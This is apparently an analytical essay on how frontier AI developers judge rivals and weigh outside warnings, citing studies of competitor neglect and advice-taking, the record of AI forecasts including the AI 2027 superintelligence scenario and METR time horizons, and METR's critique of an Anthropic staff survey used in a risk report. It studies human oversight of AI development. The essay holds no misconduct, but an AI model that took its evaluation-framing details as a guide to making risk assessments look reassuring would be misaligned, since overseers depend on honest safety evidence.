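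The excess entry occurred mainly in sessions where participants had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. They seem to have compared themselves with people in general and forgotten that everyone else in the room had volunteered for the same reason. A frontier developer could easily make this mistake by focusing on the exceptional researchers it has hired and forgetting that its rivals have hired them too. Jerry Tworek's view that a company with OpenAI's advantages should always stay ahead may be an example, since Google had large advantages too.

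People outside the laboratory also seem to neglect competitors. In *eBay's Crowded Evenings* (2010), Uri Simonsohn studied when sellers scheduled their auctions to end. Sellers crowded into the evening because many bidders are online then, but they sold less often and at lower prices in those hours. Carelessness is a poor explanation, because sellers who had probably chosen their closing time deliberately were more likely to do this, apparently because they had considered the buyers but not the other sellers.

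In *What Competition?*, Moore, Oesch and Zietsma (2007) studied company founders, professionals who had considered starting a firm but decided against it, and participants in a market-entry experiment. All three groups decided whether to enter a market mainly by how competent they thought they were, and paid relatively little attention to the strength of their competitors. Because this was also true of people who stayed out, neglecting competitors may keep some capable people from entering markets where their rivals are weak.

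### How often executives consider a rival's reaction

A company can follow its rivals closely and still not ask how they will respond to its next move. Montgomery, Moore and Urbany (2003), in *Reasoning About Competitive Reactions*, analysed interviews with 101 managers who had recently changed a price or launched a product. The managers described what they had considered at the time, and what they would ask themselves if they faced a similar decision today. In a second study, 47 executives playing a business simulation listed what they would consider before choosing a market, raising their advertising budget or cutting a price. These are the combined results:

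| What managers mentioned | Share who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Their own company's costs, goals and capacity | 89% |
| Customers | 82% |
| The market as a whole | 65% |
| Rivals' past or current behaviour | 56% |
| Rivals' expected future behaviour | 16% |
| Rivals' expected reactions to the decision | 6% |

Managers thought about rivals' reactions more when deciding on price, probably because a rival's price cut is quick and visible. Even so, only 5 percent recalled considering reactions before a past price change. When the same managers imagined a similar decision today, 18 percent mentioned reactions, and several regretted not considering them the first time.

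Montgomery and colleagues then showed the results to 96 other managers, who on average found them believable. Relatively few blamed the cost of gathering information. More often, they said that thinking about rivals had little benefit because guesses about them are uncertain and hard to justify to colleagues, whereas a company knows its own costs and capacity. Only 2 percent suggested that their rivals' moves had little effect on them.

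These percentages count only what managers mentioned unprompted, and some may have considered a rival's reaction without mentioning it. Ignoring reactions also isn't always a mistake, because predicting them would waste time in a market where competitors respond slowly or not at all. In the second study's simulation, however, rivals' moves strongly affected the results.

AI executives discuss rivals' reactions more than these managers did, at least in public. Amodei argues against stopping unilaterally by predicting what rivals would do if Anthropic stopped, and his "Race to the Top" assumes that they would copy a good practice. But a planner who only extends a rival's trend line doesn't allow for the rival's reaction. A Google planner who did this in the autumn of 2025 would have left out OpenAI's code red over Gemini 3.

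### When people overrate the competition

Cain, Moore and Haran (2015), in *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, found that people can overrate their rivals as well as underrate them, depending on how hard the task is. If people simply forgot about their rivals, they would usually underrate them. In one experiment, 160 people took an easy quiz and a hard one, each with ten questions, then estimated their own scores and everyone else's. The last column below combines averages that the paper reports separately for three groups of participants.

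| Quiz | Actual average score | Average guess at own score | Average guess at others' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7.3 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Hard | 1.9 | 4.1 | 4.6 |

On the hard quiz, people guessed that their scores were more than double what they really were, but they overestimated everyone else's by even more, so they thought they were below average. On the easy quiz, they underestimated their own scores, and others' scores slightly more.

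In the researchers' explanation, which doesn't require vanity or modesty, people have some evidence of how they did themselves and much less about anyone else, so their guesses about others stay closer to what they expected beforehand. For example, suppose a quiz is so hard that everyone scores 2 out of 10. Someone who normally expects scores of 5 might, after struggling with the questions, lower their estimate of their own score to 3 but of everyone else's only to 4.

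The participants then chose which quiz to compete on for a prize of $45 or $90. Their chance of winning depended on how they ranked among the people who chose the same quiz. They could also skip both contests and take a 10 percent chance of $15. Of the 160 participants, 103 chose the easy quiz and 33 chose the hard one. The easy contest was so crowded that 81 of those 103 would have had better prospects in the hard one.

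Half of the participants had to estimate other people's scores and choices before choosing a quiz themselves. Of these, 65 percent chose the easy quiz, compared with 64 percent of those who chose first. In an earlier version, participants correctly predicted that most people would choose the easy quiz. Cain and colleagues conclude that the main problem is that people misjudge the competition when they think about it, and they recommend giving decision makers better information about their rivals.

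Thinking about competitors may still help some people. In the earlier version, those who mentioned the amount of competition when explaining their choice had picked the better contest 72 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the others. But they may have been more careful thinkers to begin with, so a company that tells its planners to "consider the competition" can't assume it will get the same improvement.

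If AI developers make this mistake, they will underrate their rivals when they find a technical step unexpectedly easy and overrate them when they struggle. The public cases roughly fit this pattern. Google and OpenAI each declared a code red just after a rival outdid them, and each may have overestimated the immediate danger. Anthropic's Logan Graham probably underrated OpenAI just after his own company succeeded with Mythos. But three cases could fit by chance, and all three companies had other reasons for what they believed.

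### Do leaders learn more from their rivals than laggards do?

A company's position may also affect what it learns from a rival. In *Learning from Omission Errors*, an anonymous draft submitted to the journal Organization Science, 123 online volunteers played managers at a car company. Over 20 rounds they approved or rejected proposed cars, whose profit or loss depended on their engine, transmission and body. Managers saw the loss when they launched a bad car, but normally learned nothing from rejecting a good one. Some participants could also see a competitor's cars and results.

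Participants who were ahead of the competitor seemed to learn from the good cars they had rejected. Each good car they had recently rejected was associated with almost double the odds that their next decision would be right. Participants who were behind seemed to learn only from the bad cars they had launched. The draft's explanation is that laggards concentrate on their own visible mistakes, while leaders have more attention to spare for the competitor. A follow-up experiment measured attention to the competitor by asking participants to rate their own attention and to recall the smallest number of stars shown beside the competitor's cars in any round. Participants who had spent more rounds ahead paid more attention.

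This evidence is weak. Judging by the number of decisions in the analysis, only 26 of the 123 volunteers could see a competitor. Several results pass only a lenient statistical test. The estimate of how much laggards learned from rejected cars was also positive, though too imprecise to rule out zero, and the difference between leaders and laggards could easily be due to chance.

Chinese AI developers don't behave like the laggards in this experiment. Anthropic says MiniMax began copying a new Claude model almost as soon as it came out. A follower that can copy a leader's product has a strong reason to watch the leader, whereas the volunteers could only look for patterns in a table.

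### How far people move towards advice

When an adviser disagrees with someone's estimate, psychologists use the weight of advice to measure how much the person changes it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a planner at a frontier developer thinks a rival needs 12 months to catch up. An outside evaluator estimates 4 months, and the planner settles on 10. The planner has moved 2 of the 8 months between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is (10 − 12) / (4 − 12) = 0.25. The weight would be 0 if the planner had ignored the evaluator and 1 if the planner had adopted the evaluator's figure.

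In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger asked people for the dates of historical events, showed them someone else's answers and let them revise their own. On average, people moved less than halfway towards the other person's answer. They gave good advisers more weight than poor ones, but advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one. Yaniv and Kleinberger suggest that people favour their own estimates because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's.

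Phoebe Bailey and colleagues combined more than a hundred datasets in *A Meta-Analysis of the Weight of Advice in Decision-Making* (2022). On average, people gave advice a weight of about 0.39.

Whether 0.39 is too low depends on how good the adviser is. If neither person tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent, the weight that gives the most accurate final estimate is

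best weight = (own error)² / ((own error)² + (adviser's error)²)

where each error is the typical size of that person's mistakes.

| Adviser's typical error | Best weight of advice |
|---|---|
| Half as large as one's own | 0.80 |
| The same | 0.50 |
| Twice as large | 0.20 |

In laboratory experiments, the adviser is often another participant who is about as accurate on average, so a weight of 0.5 is a sensible benchmark. A frontier developer would need to consider who knows more about the subject. The planner who moved only a quarter of the way was treating the evaluator's typical error as about 1.7 times the planner's own. This might be reasonable if the question were about the planner's own internal model, which the evaluator may not have seen. It is harder to justify for a question about a rival, whose internal model the planner hasn't seen either.

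An average weight of 0.39 would do little harm if everyone moved 39 percent of the way toward the adviser's estimate. With an equally good adviser, moving halfway cuts the expected squared error by 50 percent, and moving 39 percent of the way cuts it by 48 percent. But Jack Soll and Richard Larrick found in *Strategies for Revising Judgment* (2009) that people often kept their first estimate unchanged and at other times moved about halfway. A person who ignored advice 22 percent of the time and otherwise moved halfway would also have an average weight of 0.39, but their expected squared error would fall by only 39 percent.

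People sometimes rely too little on advice and sometimes too much. In *Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice* (2007), Francesca Gino and Don Moore asked participants to guess people's weight from photographs. Participants relied too little on advice when the photographs were clear and too much when they were blurred. Judging a rival's hidden model is more like guessing from a blurred photograph, which is some reason to expect developers to listen. But in *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy* (2011), Kelly See and colleagues found that people with more power took less advice, partly because they were more confident. This may apply to executives who decide whether to release a model, since they have a great deal of power within their companies.

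None of these participants had much to lose by accepting the advice, whereas a company that accepts that its safety case is unsound may have to delay a product that hundreds of people have worked on. Laboratory studies that ask about dates and photographs don't show how much weight people give to advice when they have a lot to lose by accepting it.

### Do companies prefer their own people's ideas?

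Engineers have long talked of a "not invented here" syndrome, in which a team rejects ideas because they come from outside. Ralph Katz and Thomas Allen's *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome* (1982) looked for it in 50 project teams at one company's research laboratory. Performance fell in teams whose members had worked together for several years, and those teams also talked less to outside experts. The findings are suggestive, but they don't show that any team rejected a good idea because it came from outside.

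Tanya Menon and Jeffrey Pfeffer found almost the reverse in *Valuing Internal vs. External Knowledge* (2003). One of their cases was Fresh Choice, an American restaurant chain whose managers admired the ideas of a rival called Zoopa. After Fresh Choice bought Zoopa and the Zoopa staff became colleagues, the managers valued their ideas less.

Menon and Pfeffer suggest two reasons why managers might value a competitor's ideas more than a colleague's. The first is that a manager who learns from a competitor looks enterprising, while one who learns from a colleague may seem to be admitting that the colleague is better, and the two may later compete for the same promotion. The second is that managers see much more of their colleagues' ideas, including the faults, while a competitor's ideas are harder to get and seem more special.

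In *Tainted Knowledge vs. Tempting Knowledge* (2006), Menon, Leigh Thompson and Hoon-Seok Choi compared how people responded to a good idea from a rival in their own organisation and to one from a rival at a competing organisation. People were more inclined to avoid the internal rival's idea and to seek out the external rival's. The researchers attributed this to the greater threat that an internal rival poses to a person's standing.

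These studies are evidence against a general bias in favour of insiders. They also suggest that how a company treats its employees' warnings is a poor standard for judging how it treats warnings from outside. If managers give both kinds too little weight, comparing them could show no difference.

But Menon and her colleagues studied ideas that people hoped would help them succeed. A frontier developer may be eager to learn how a competitor trains its models but much less eager to hear from an outside reviewer that its own model is unsafe. An independent evaluator such as METR is also neither a colleague nor a competitor, so its staff don't threaten a manager's chance of promotion or offer the manager an advantage over a rival. These experiments therefore give little guidance on how developers treat outside safety reviewers.

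### When scepticism is right

Suppose that 5 percent of new models have a serious flaw that their developer has missed. An outside reviewer warns about 80 percent of the flawed models but also, mistakenly, about 20 percent of the sound ones. This is what happens with 1,000 models:

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer warns | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| Reviewer doesn't warn | 10 | 760 | 770 |
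| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 230 models the reviewer warns about, 40, or about 17 percent, are flawed, so an executive who thinks a particular warning is probably a false alarm is correct. The reviewer is still reasonably good at the job, and a warning more than triples the chance that the model is flawed.

A reviewer with this record could quickly lose credibility, especially if people punish bad advice more than they reward good advice, as Yaniv and Kleinberger found. The failed warning of May 1973 did similar damage in Israel before the real attack in October. A company can guard against this by recording how often each source warns about models that turn out to be sound and how often it warns about flawed ones, then comparing the two rates instead of only counting false alarms.

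The result depends heavily on how common flaws are. The same warning would raise the probability of a flaw to about 4 percent if 1 percent of models were flawed, and to 50 percent if 20 percent were. A developer and a reviewer who agree on how reliable a test is could still disagree strongly about what its result means. In that case, they would make more progress by discussing how often models like this one have had serious flaws.

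A warning that is probably wrong can still be worth acting on. If a precaution would completely prevent a loss, it is worth taking when

probability of the loss > cost of the precaution / size of the loss

If the flaw would cause $10 billion of harm and a delay to fix it would cost $1 billion, the company should delay when the probability of the flaw is above 10 percent. The warning raises that probability from 5 to 17 percent, so the company should change its decision from release to delay, even though the model is probably sound. If the delay would cost $3 billion, the threshold is 30 percent and the company should release the model despite the warning. The threshold also rises if the precaution is unreliable. If a $1 billion delay would fix only half of such flaws, the threshold is 20 percent.

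In the $3 billion case, the company's third option is to check the warning with a second reviewer who is just as accurate and whose mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's. If the second reviewer also warns, the probability that the model is flawed rises from 17 percent to 46 percent, which is enough to justify the delay. If the second reviewer finds nothing wrong, the probability falls back to 5 percent.

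Releasing the model without checking has an expected cost of $1.74 billion (17.4 percent of $10 billion). With the second review, the expected cost of delays and remaining flaws is $1.26 billion, so the review is worth up to about $480 million. It would be worth much less if both reviewers relied on the same evidence from the company, because they would then tend to make the same mistakes.

These calculations count all of the harm, but a company may count only its own share. If $4 billion of the $10 billion would fall on the company and the rest on other people, the company's threshold for the $1 billion delay is 25 percent instead of 10. It could accept that the probability is 17 percent and still release the model without delay. It would have given the warning the right weight and ignored the $6 billion of harm to other people, but an outsider might accuse it of discounting the warning.

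The incentives are reversed when the warning is that a rival is close. The usual precaution is to speed up. The company keeps most of the benefit of staying ahead, while the public bears part of the risk from hurried safety work, so the company will tend to act too readily. A frontier developer could therefore judge the probability behind every warning correctly and still respond faster to news about its rivals than to news about its own models.

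## Have outside forecasters been right about AI progress?

Outside forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress by large margins. Many of them have published predictions with numbers and dates, and enough of those dates have passed to check their accuracy. How much weight a developer should give to outside warnings about the pace of AI depends partly on this record.

### What the experts expected

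The most systematic forecasts probably come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict events, launched the three-year project with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. LEAP also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests (Forecasting Research Institute, *Introducing LEAP*, 2025).

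About once a month the institute asks the panel to predict what some measurable quantity will be by a given date. Panellists answer with numbers, often including a range, and many explain their reasoning. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts answered one survey, including 97 research staff from policy think tanks and 60 economists, so more than half studied AI's effects or policy rather than building it.

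In November and December 2025, a LEAP survey asked experts about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best score would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, almost five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

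There were only 15 problems, though, and GPT-5.2 solved five. According to a comment under the institute's post, when LEAP asked the question, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. A model able to solve 14 percent of such problems would get five or more right by luck about 5 percent of the time. Several models took the test and only the best score counts, so the chance of a lucky result is a bit higher. The experts were still too pessimistic, but the exact size of their error means little with so few problems.

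One model also roughly matched LEAP's time-horizon forecasts for the end of 2026 before the survey had closed. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked how long the best time horizon at 80 percent success would be by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

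That was 18 minutes short of the experts' median, so the forecast had not yet proved too low, though it probably has by now. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that, in METR's November update, GPT-6 Astra completes tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at METR's usual 50 percent success rate. In April, the best horizon at that rate was about 12 hours, eight times the best horizon at 80 percent. At the same ratio, a 40-hour week corresponds to five hours at 80 percent.

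The institute had found the same pattern in a forecasting tournament it ran in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. In September 2025 it reported that both groups had underestimated progress on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

### Why benchmark forecasts tend to come out low

Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours and sits on the LEAP panel, graded his own forecasts along with other people's. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The best score was 40 percent by the end of 2025 and reached 94 percent in September 2026. Todd gives two reasons for his misses in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

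One is that he misread the shape of the curve. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so steady improvement adds little at first and much more later. Suppose a model solves 2 percent of a benchmark's problems and its odds of solving one double every three months. It will score 4 percent after three months, 25 percent after a year and 57 percent after eighteen months. A forecaster who saw the first two-point gain and expected the same gain every quarter would predict 10 percent after a year and 14 percent after eighteen months.

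Todd was also unsure which trend to extend. Epoch AI calculates that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, at about the time developers started training models to reason at length. In early 2025 nobody could be sure that this would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. That was sensible at the time, but the faster rate continued, so those forecasts were too low.

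One wrong input can badly distort a forecast. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra built a detailed model of when transformative AI might arrive. According to a retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she did well on spending and the price of computing, but assumed that training methods would improve by 30 percent a year when they actually improved by about 200 percent. She based her estimate mainly on research on an easy image-recognition task, on which most of the improvements had already been made.

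### People who already expected rapid progress

Outsiders who follow AI closely did better on benchmarks. At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to forecast 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* grades the forecasts of the 421 people who answered. Most found the survey through X or the site's newsletter, and most were fairly new to the field. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

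| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, security puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real programming problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
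| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The survey's respondents had some help, because OpenAI announced much higher scores for its o3 model while the survey was open. Their forecasts for Cybench, a hacking test, were wrong partly because many of them misjudged what companies would publish. They expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because doing so would attract scrutiny.

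The revenue figure was partly out of date, but that explains only some of the error. The companies were actually earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to $19.2 billion at most, but it grew nearly fivefold.

In this survey, respondents who expected transformative AI by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Cotra, who came third, writes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

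### The AI 2027 scenario

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. *AI 2027* describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates its own programming and then its own research, and reaches superintelligence in 2027. The scenario includes many numbers, so the group can measure how fast real events are moving compared with the story. A pace of 65 percent means that progress that takes 65 days in the scenario takes 100 days in reality.

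AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (early 2026) puts the pace of measurable progress in 2025 at roughly that level. It counts SWE-bench Verified among the clear misses. The AI 2027 scenario had the best score rising from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted.

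The 65 percent is an average of category averages, which the forecasters used because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. A plain average of the 15 gives 75 percent, and the median is 84 percent. The forecasters also found an error in their published graph of coding time horizons. Real horizons grew at 66 percent of the pace shown in that graph, but at 104 percent of the pace their model had actually implied.

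In August the authors regraded the scenario at 70 to 90 percent, and Kokotajlo settled on about 75. The higher grade may partly reflect real progress catching up with the scenario. But *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says the authors also dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which removed one of the scenario's worst results from the average.

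It is also unclear whose forecast these grades apply to. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers was 2030, about three years later than in the story. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate than the earlier date their model gave.

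For a company judging its competitors, the scenario's most relevant mistake may be about the size of the leader's advantage rather than the pace of progress. The scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but by early 2026 the authors thought the leading American company was zero to two months ahead. A developer that planned around the story would have wrongly expected the leader to have time to spare.

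Kokotajlo had a good record before *AI 2027*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises a forecast he wrote in 2021 about the following five years. But the United States restricted chip exports to China, and AI beat people at the game Diplomacy, well before he expected, and AI-generated propaganda spread less than he had predicted. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*, so his praise isn't neutral.

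### Benchmarks against work inside OpenAI and Google

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) made the opposite complaint to Todd's, using OpenAI's and Google's figures on AI agents working for their own researchers. He calculates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Time horizons estimated from models' ECI scores were 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's, and the original *AI 2027* forecast was more than 100 times too long.

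Some of this gap comes from measuring task length by different people's speeds. Naam notes that a specialist might finish a job up to ten times faster than the people METR timed. If OpenAI's staff estimate how long a task would take one of them, dividing the factor of 33 by ten leaves horizons three to four times too long. At the latest reported rate, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months, real work would then be six or seven months behind the benchmarks, which is still a meaningful delay. Ten is the upper end of the range, so the true discrepancy is probably larger.

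Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough check over a slightly longer period. From March to October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting an S-shaped curve through the two points for each month gives these horizons:

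| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 19 months |

The bottom row supports Naam, while the top row looks much more like the benchmark trend. Both are imprecise, especially the bottom one, which extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the data. But they suggest that Naam and the forecasters he criticises could both be right about the same agents. The agents are quickly getting better at completing long tasks some of the time, but only slowly getting better at completing short tasks reliably.

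A plausible explanation is that agents fail many short tasks for reasons unrelated to length. A researcher may have forgotten to mention something, or the agent may lack information about the company's practices. Benchmark designers remove such problems so that a program can mark the answers. A better model solves harder technical problems but still lacks the information its user left out.

The agents' success also depends heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they gave agents harder tasks as the models improved, the figures understate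 the improvement.

This helps to explain why forecasters erred in opposite directions. Most experts on the LEAP panel predicted test scores, which rose faster than they expected. *AI 2027* and the trend lines Naam criticises used test scores to predict how much work AI would take over, which has happened more slowly than forecast. Revenue doesn't fit this pattern neatly. It measures real use but still grew faster than nearly everyone expected, evidently because customers will pay a great deal for an assistant whose work they have to check.

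### The limits of METR's measurements

Neither METR nor the AI Futures Project seems to have answered Naam directly by early December, but both had already conceded part of his case. In August the AI Futures Project wrote that its reliance on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows how long a time horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The group now gives more weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

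METR has long said that its tasks differ from ordinary work, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists the differences that METR acknowledges. A program marks the tasks, they don't involve working with or competing against anyone, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. Witkin goes further and argues that we can learn almost nothing of substance from the graph, partly because METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. Timing such a group could make every horizon too long or too short, but it wouldn't by itself make the horizons grow unless the error were worse for longer tasks.

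The measurements have also become less precise as models have improved. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so the estimate of 12 hours came with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

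Even people who know the measure well have struggled to predict it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, thought models might reach a 50 percent horizon of eight hours by August 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) admits that nothing like this happened. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) withdrew the forecast as much too conservative. If Astra's horizon is about a working week (40 hours), the outcome is near the top of her original range.

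On 20 November METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these, models designed new tests of AI capability and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results partly support Naam's view, although METR also found that progress on tasks a program can check was still exponential.

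### Forecasts from inside the companies

Executives at frontier developers have seen the internal models, which might help them forecast better than outsiders, but they also have an incentive to impress investors. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of LEAP's forecasts fall far short of what the leaders of AI companies warn about. Todd thinks the leaders have been closer to the truth over the past 18 months. He thinks they were only slightly too optimistic, and that someone would have done well to assume that anything they promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

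*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, is harsher. It had settled five predictions by September, and the only one that came true was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures include Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks "the loudest" predictions, so this isn't a fair sample. But Amodei's and Altman's failed predictions were about ordinary work, while the successful one was about a test score.

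Inside information is also hard for outsiders to use when a company doesn't explain it. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview cited a fourfold gain in its employees' productivity. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt complains that nobody outside can tell what this means. If it means that AI helps as much as having every employee work four times faster, he calculates the effect on AI progress as follows:

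(2/3 × 4^0.55) + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

The exponent is there because researchers also need computing power for experiments, so making them four times faster only roughly doubles the pace of research. About two-thirds of progress comes from research and the rest from larger training runs. Greenblatt himself guesses that AI helps as much as working 1.55 times faster, which by the same formula speeds up progress by only about 18 percent. If he became convinced that AI helps as much as working four times faster, he would expect it to automate programming in about 1.3 years instead of four years.

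Anthropic has made the bold prediction that AI matching top experts across many fields could exist by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt turns this into a testable claim and gives it about a 6 percent chance of coming true. He thinks Anthropic deserves some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes it had been more precise and had included intermediate milestones.

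### Which forecasts can be scored

A forecast can be scored fairly only if it has a date, a number and an agreed way to measure the result. The LEAP forecasts on LiveCodeBench Pro and time horizons meet this standard. So does a disagreement that the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* recounts. The statistician Nate Silver said AI would match the best human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen said one to two. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the institute's analysis suggested by July 2026 that AI had matched superforecasters on the institute's own set of questions, so Cowen was right on that measure.

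LEAP's best-known forecast can't be scored yet. The median expert gives an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, and if that happens, expects it in 2050. The panel's votes will also settle some nearer questions, such as what share of panellists will say in 2030 that progress was slow, moderate or rapid. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) objects that even the slow scenario describes something close to general intelligence, so the answers may reveal little about what people expect. The institute at first misreported these answers and corrected its report after critics pointed out the error.

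Conditional forecasts are even harder to judge. Since August, the AI Futures Project has predicted what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Anthropic has since paused releases and postponed a training run. If the predicted AI doesn't arrive by the forecast dates, the AI Futures Project could reasonably say that the condition wasn't met, and it would be hard to tell whether the forecast was also wrong.

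Scoring forecasts before their deadlines also makes forecasters look too cautious, because forecasts that are too low can be proved wrong early. If a model scores 40 percent on a benchmark in 2026, a forecast of 30 percent by the end of 2030 is already too low, but nobody can call a forecast of 90 percent too high until the deadline. Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI relies partly on forecasts for the end of 2026 that AI had already exceeded by October.

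## What have AI developers done with warnings from outside?

A warning about one of a company's own models is harder to set aside than a general forecast about AI, and enough such warnings have become public to compare how companies handled them. For each case, it helps to know how specific the warning was, whether it reached decision-makers, whether they answered it, what changed, and what later evidence showed.

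### METR and the survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low" because Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the job of an entry-level researcher. The company had few tests left that could show the model couldn't do that job. Opus 4.6 scored close to the maximum on most tasks in one internal set. On another it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 limit Anthropic had chosen for ruling out that the model could replace an entry-level researcher.

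Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether better tools and supporting software could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none thought this was more likely than not.

Anthropic showed METR the survey questions. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR objected most strongly to the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1 percent had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 45 percent. If all 16 employees had put it at 30 percent, the survey would have recorded a unanimous no, although 30 percent is nowhere near "very low". METR suggested adding an option for less than 1 percent or letting people write in a number.

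METR also doubted that employees can judge this sort of thing accurately. In its 2025 randomised trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, when the tools had made them 19 percent slower. The 16 Anthropic employees estimated their own productivity gains at anywhere from 30 to 700 percent.

The survey's framing may have nudged people towards reassuring answers. Anthropic told them at the top that the survey was a main input for "ruling out or in" a higher danger level, and it put the crucial question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered this a minor problem, and gave the sample size the same rating. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 people at random, the fact that none of them disagreed would be compatible with about 17 percent of its technical staff disagreeing.

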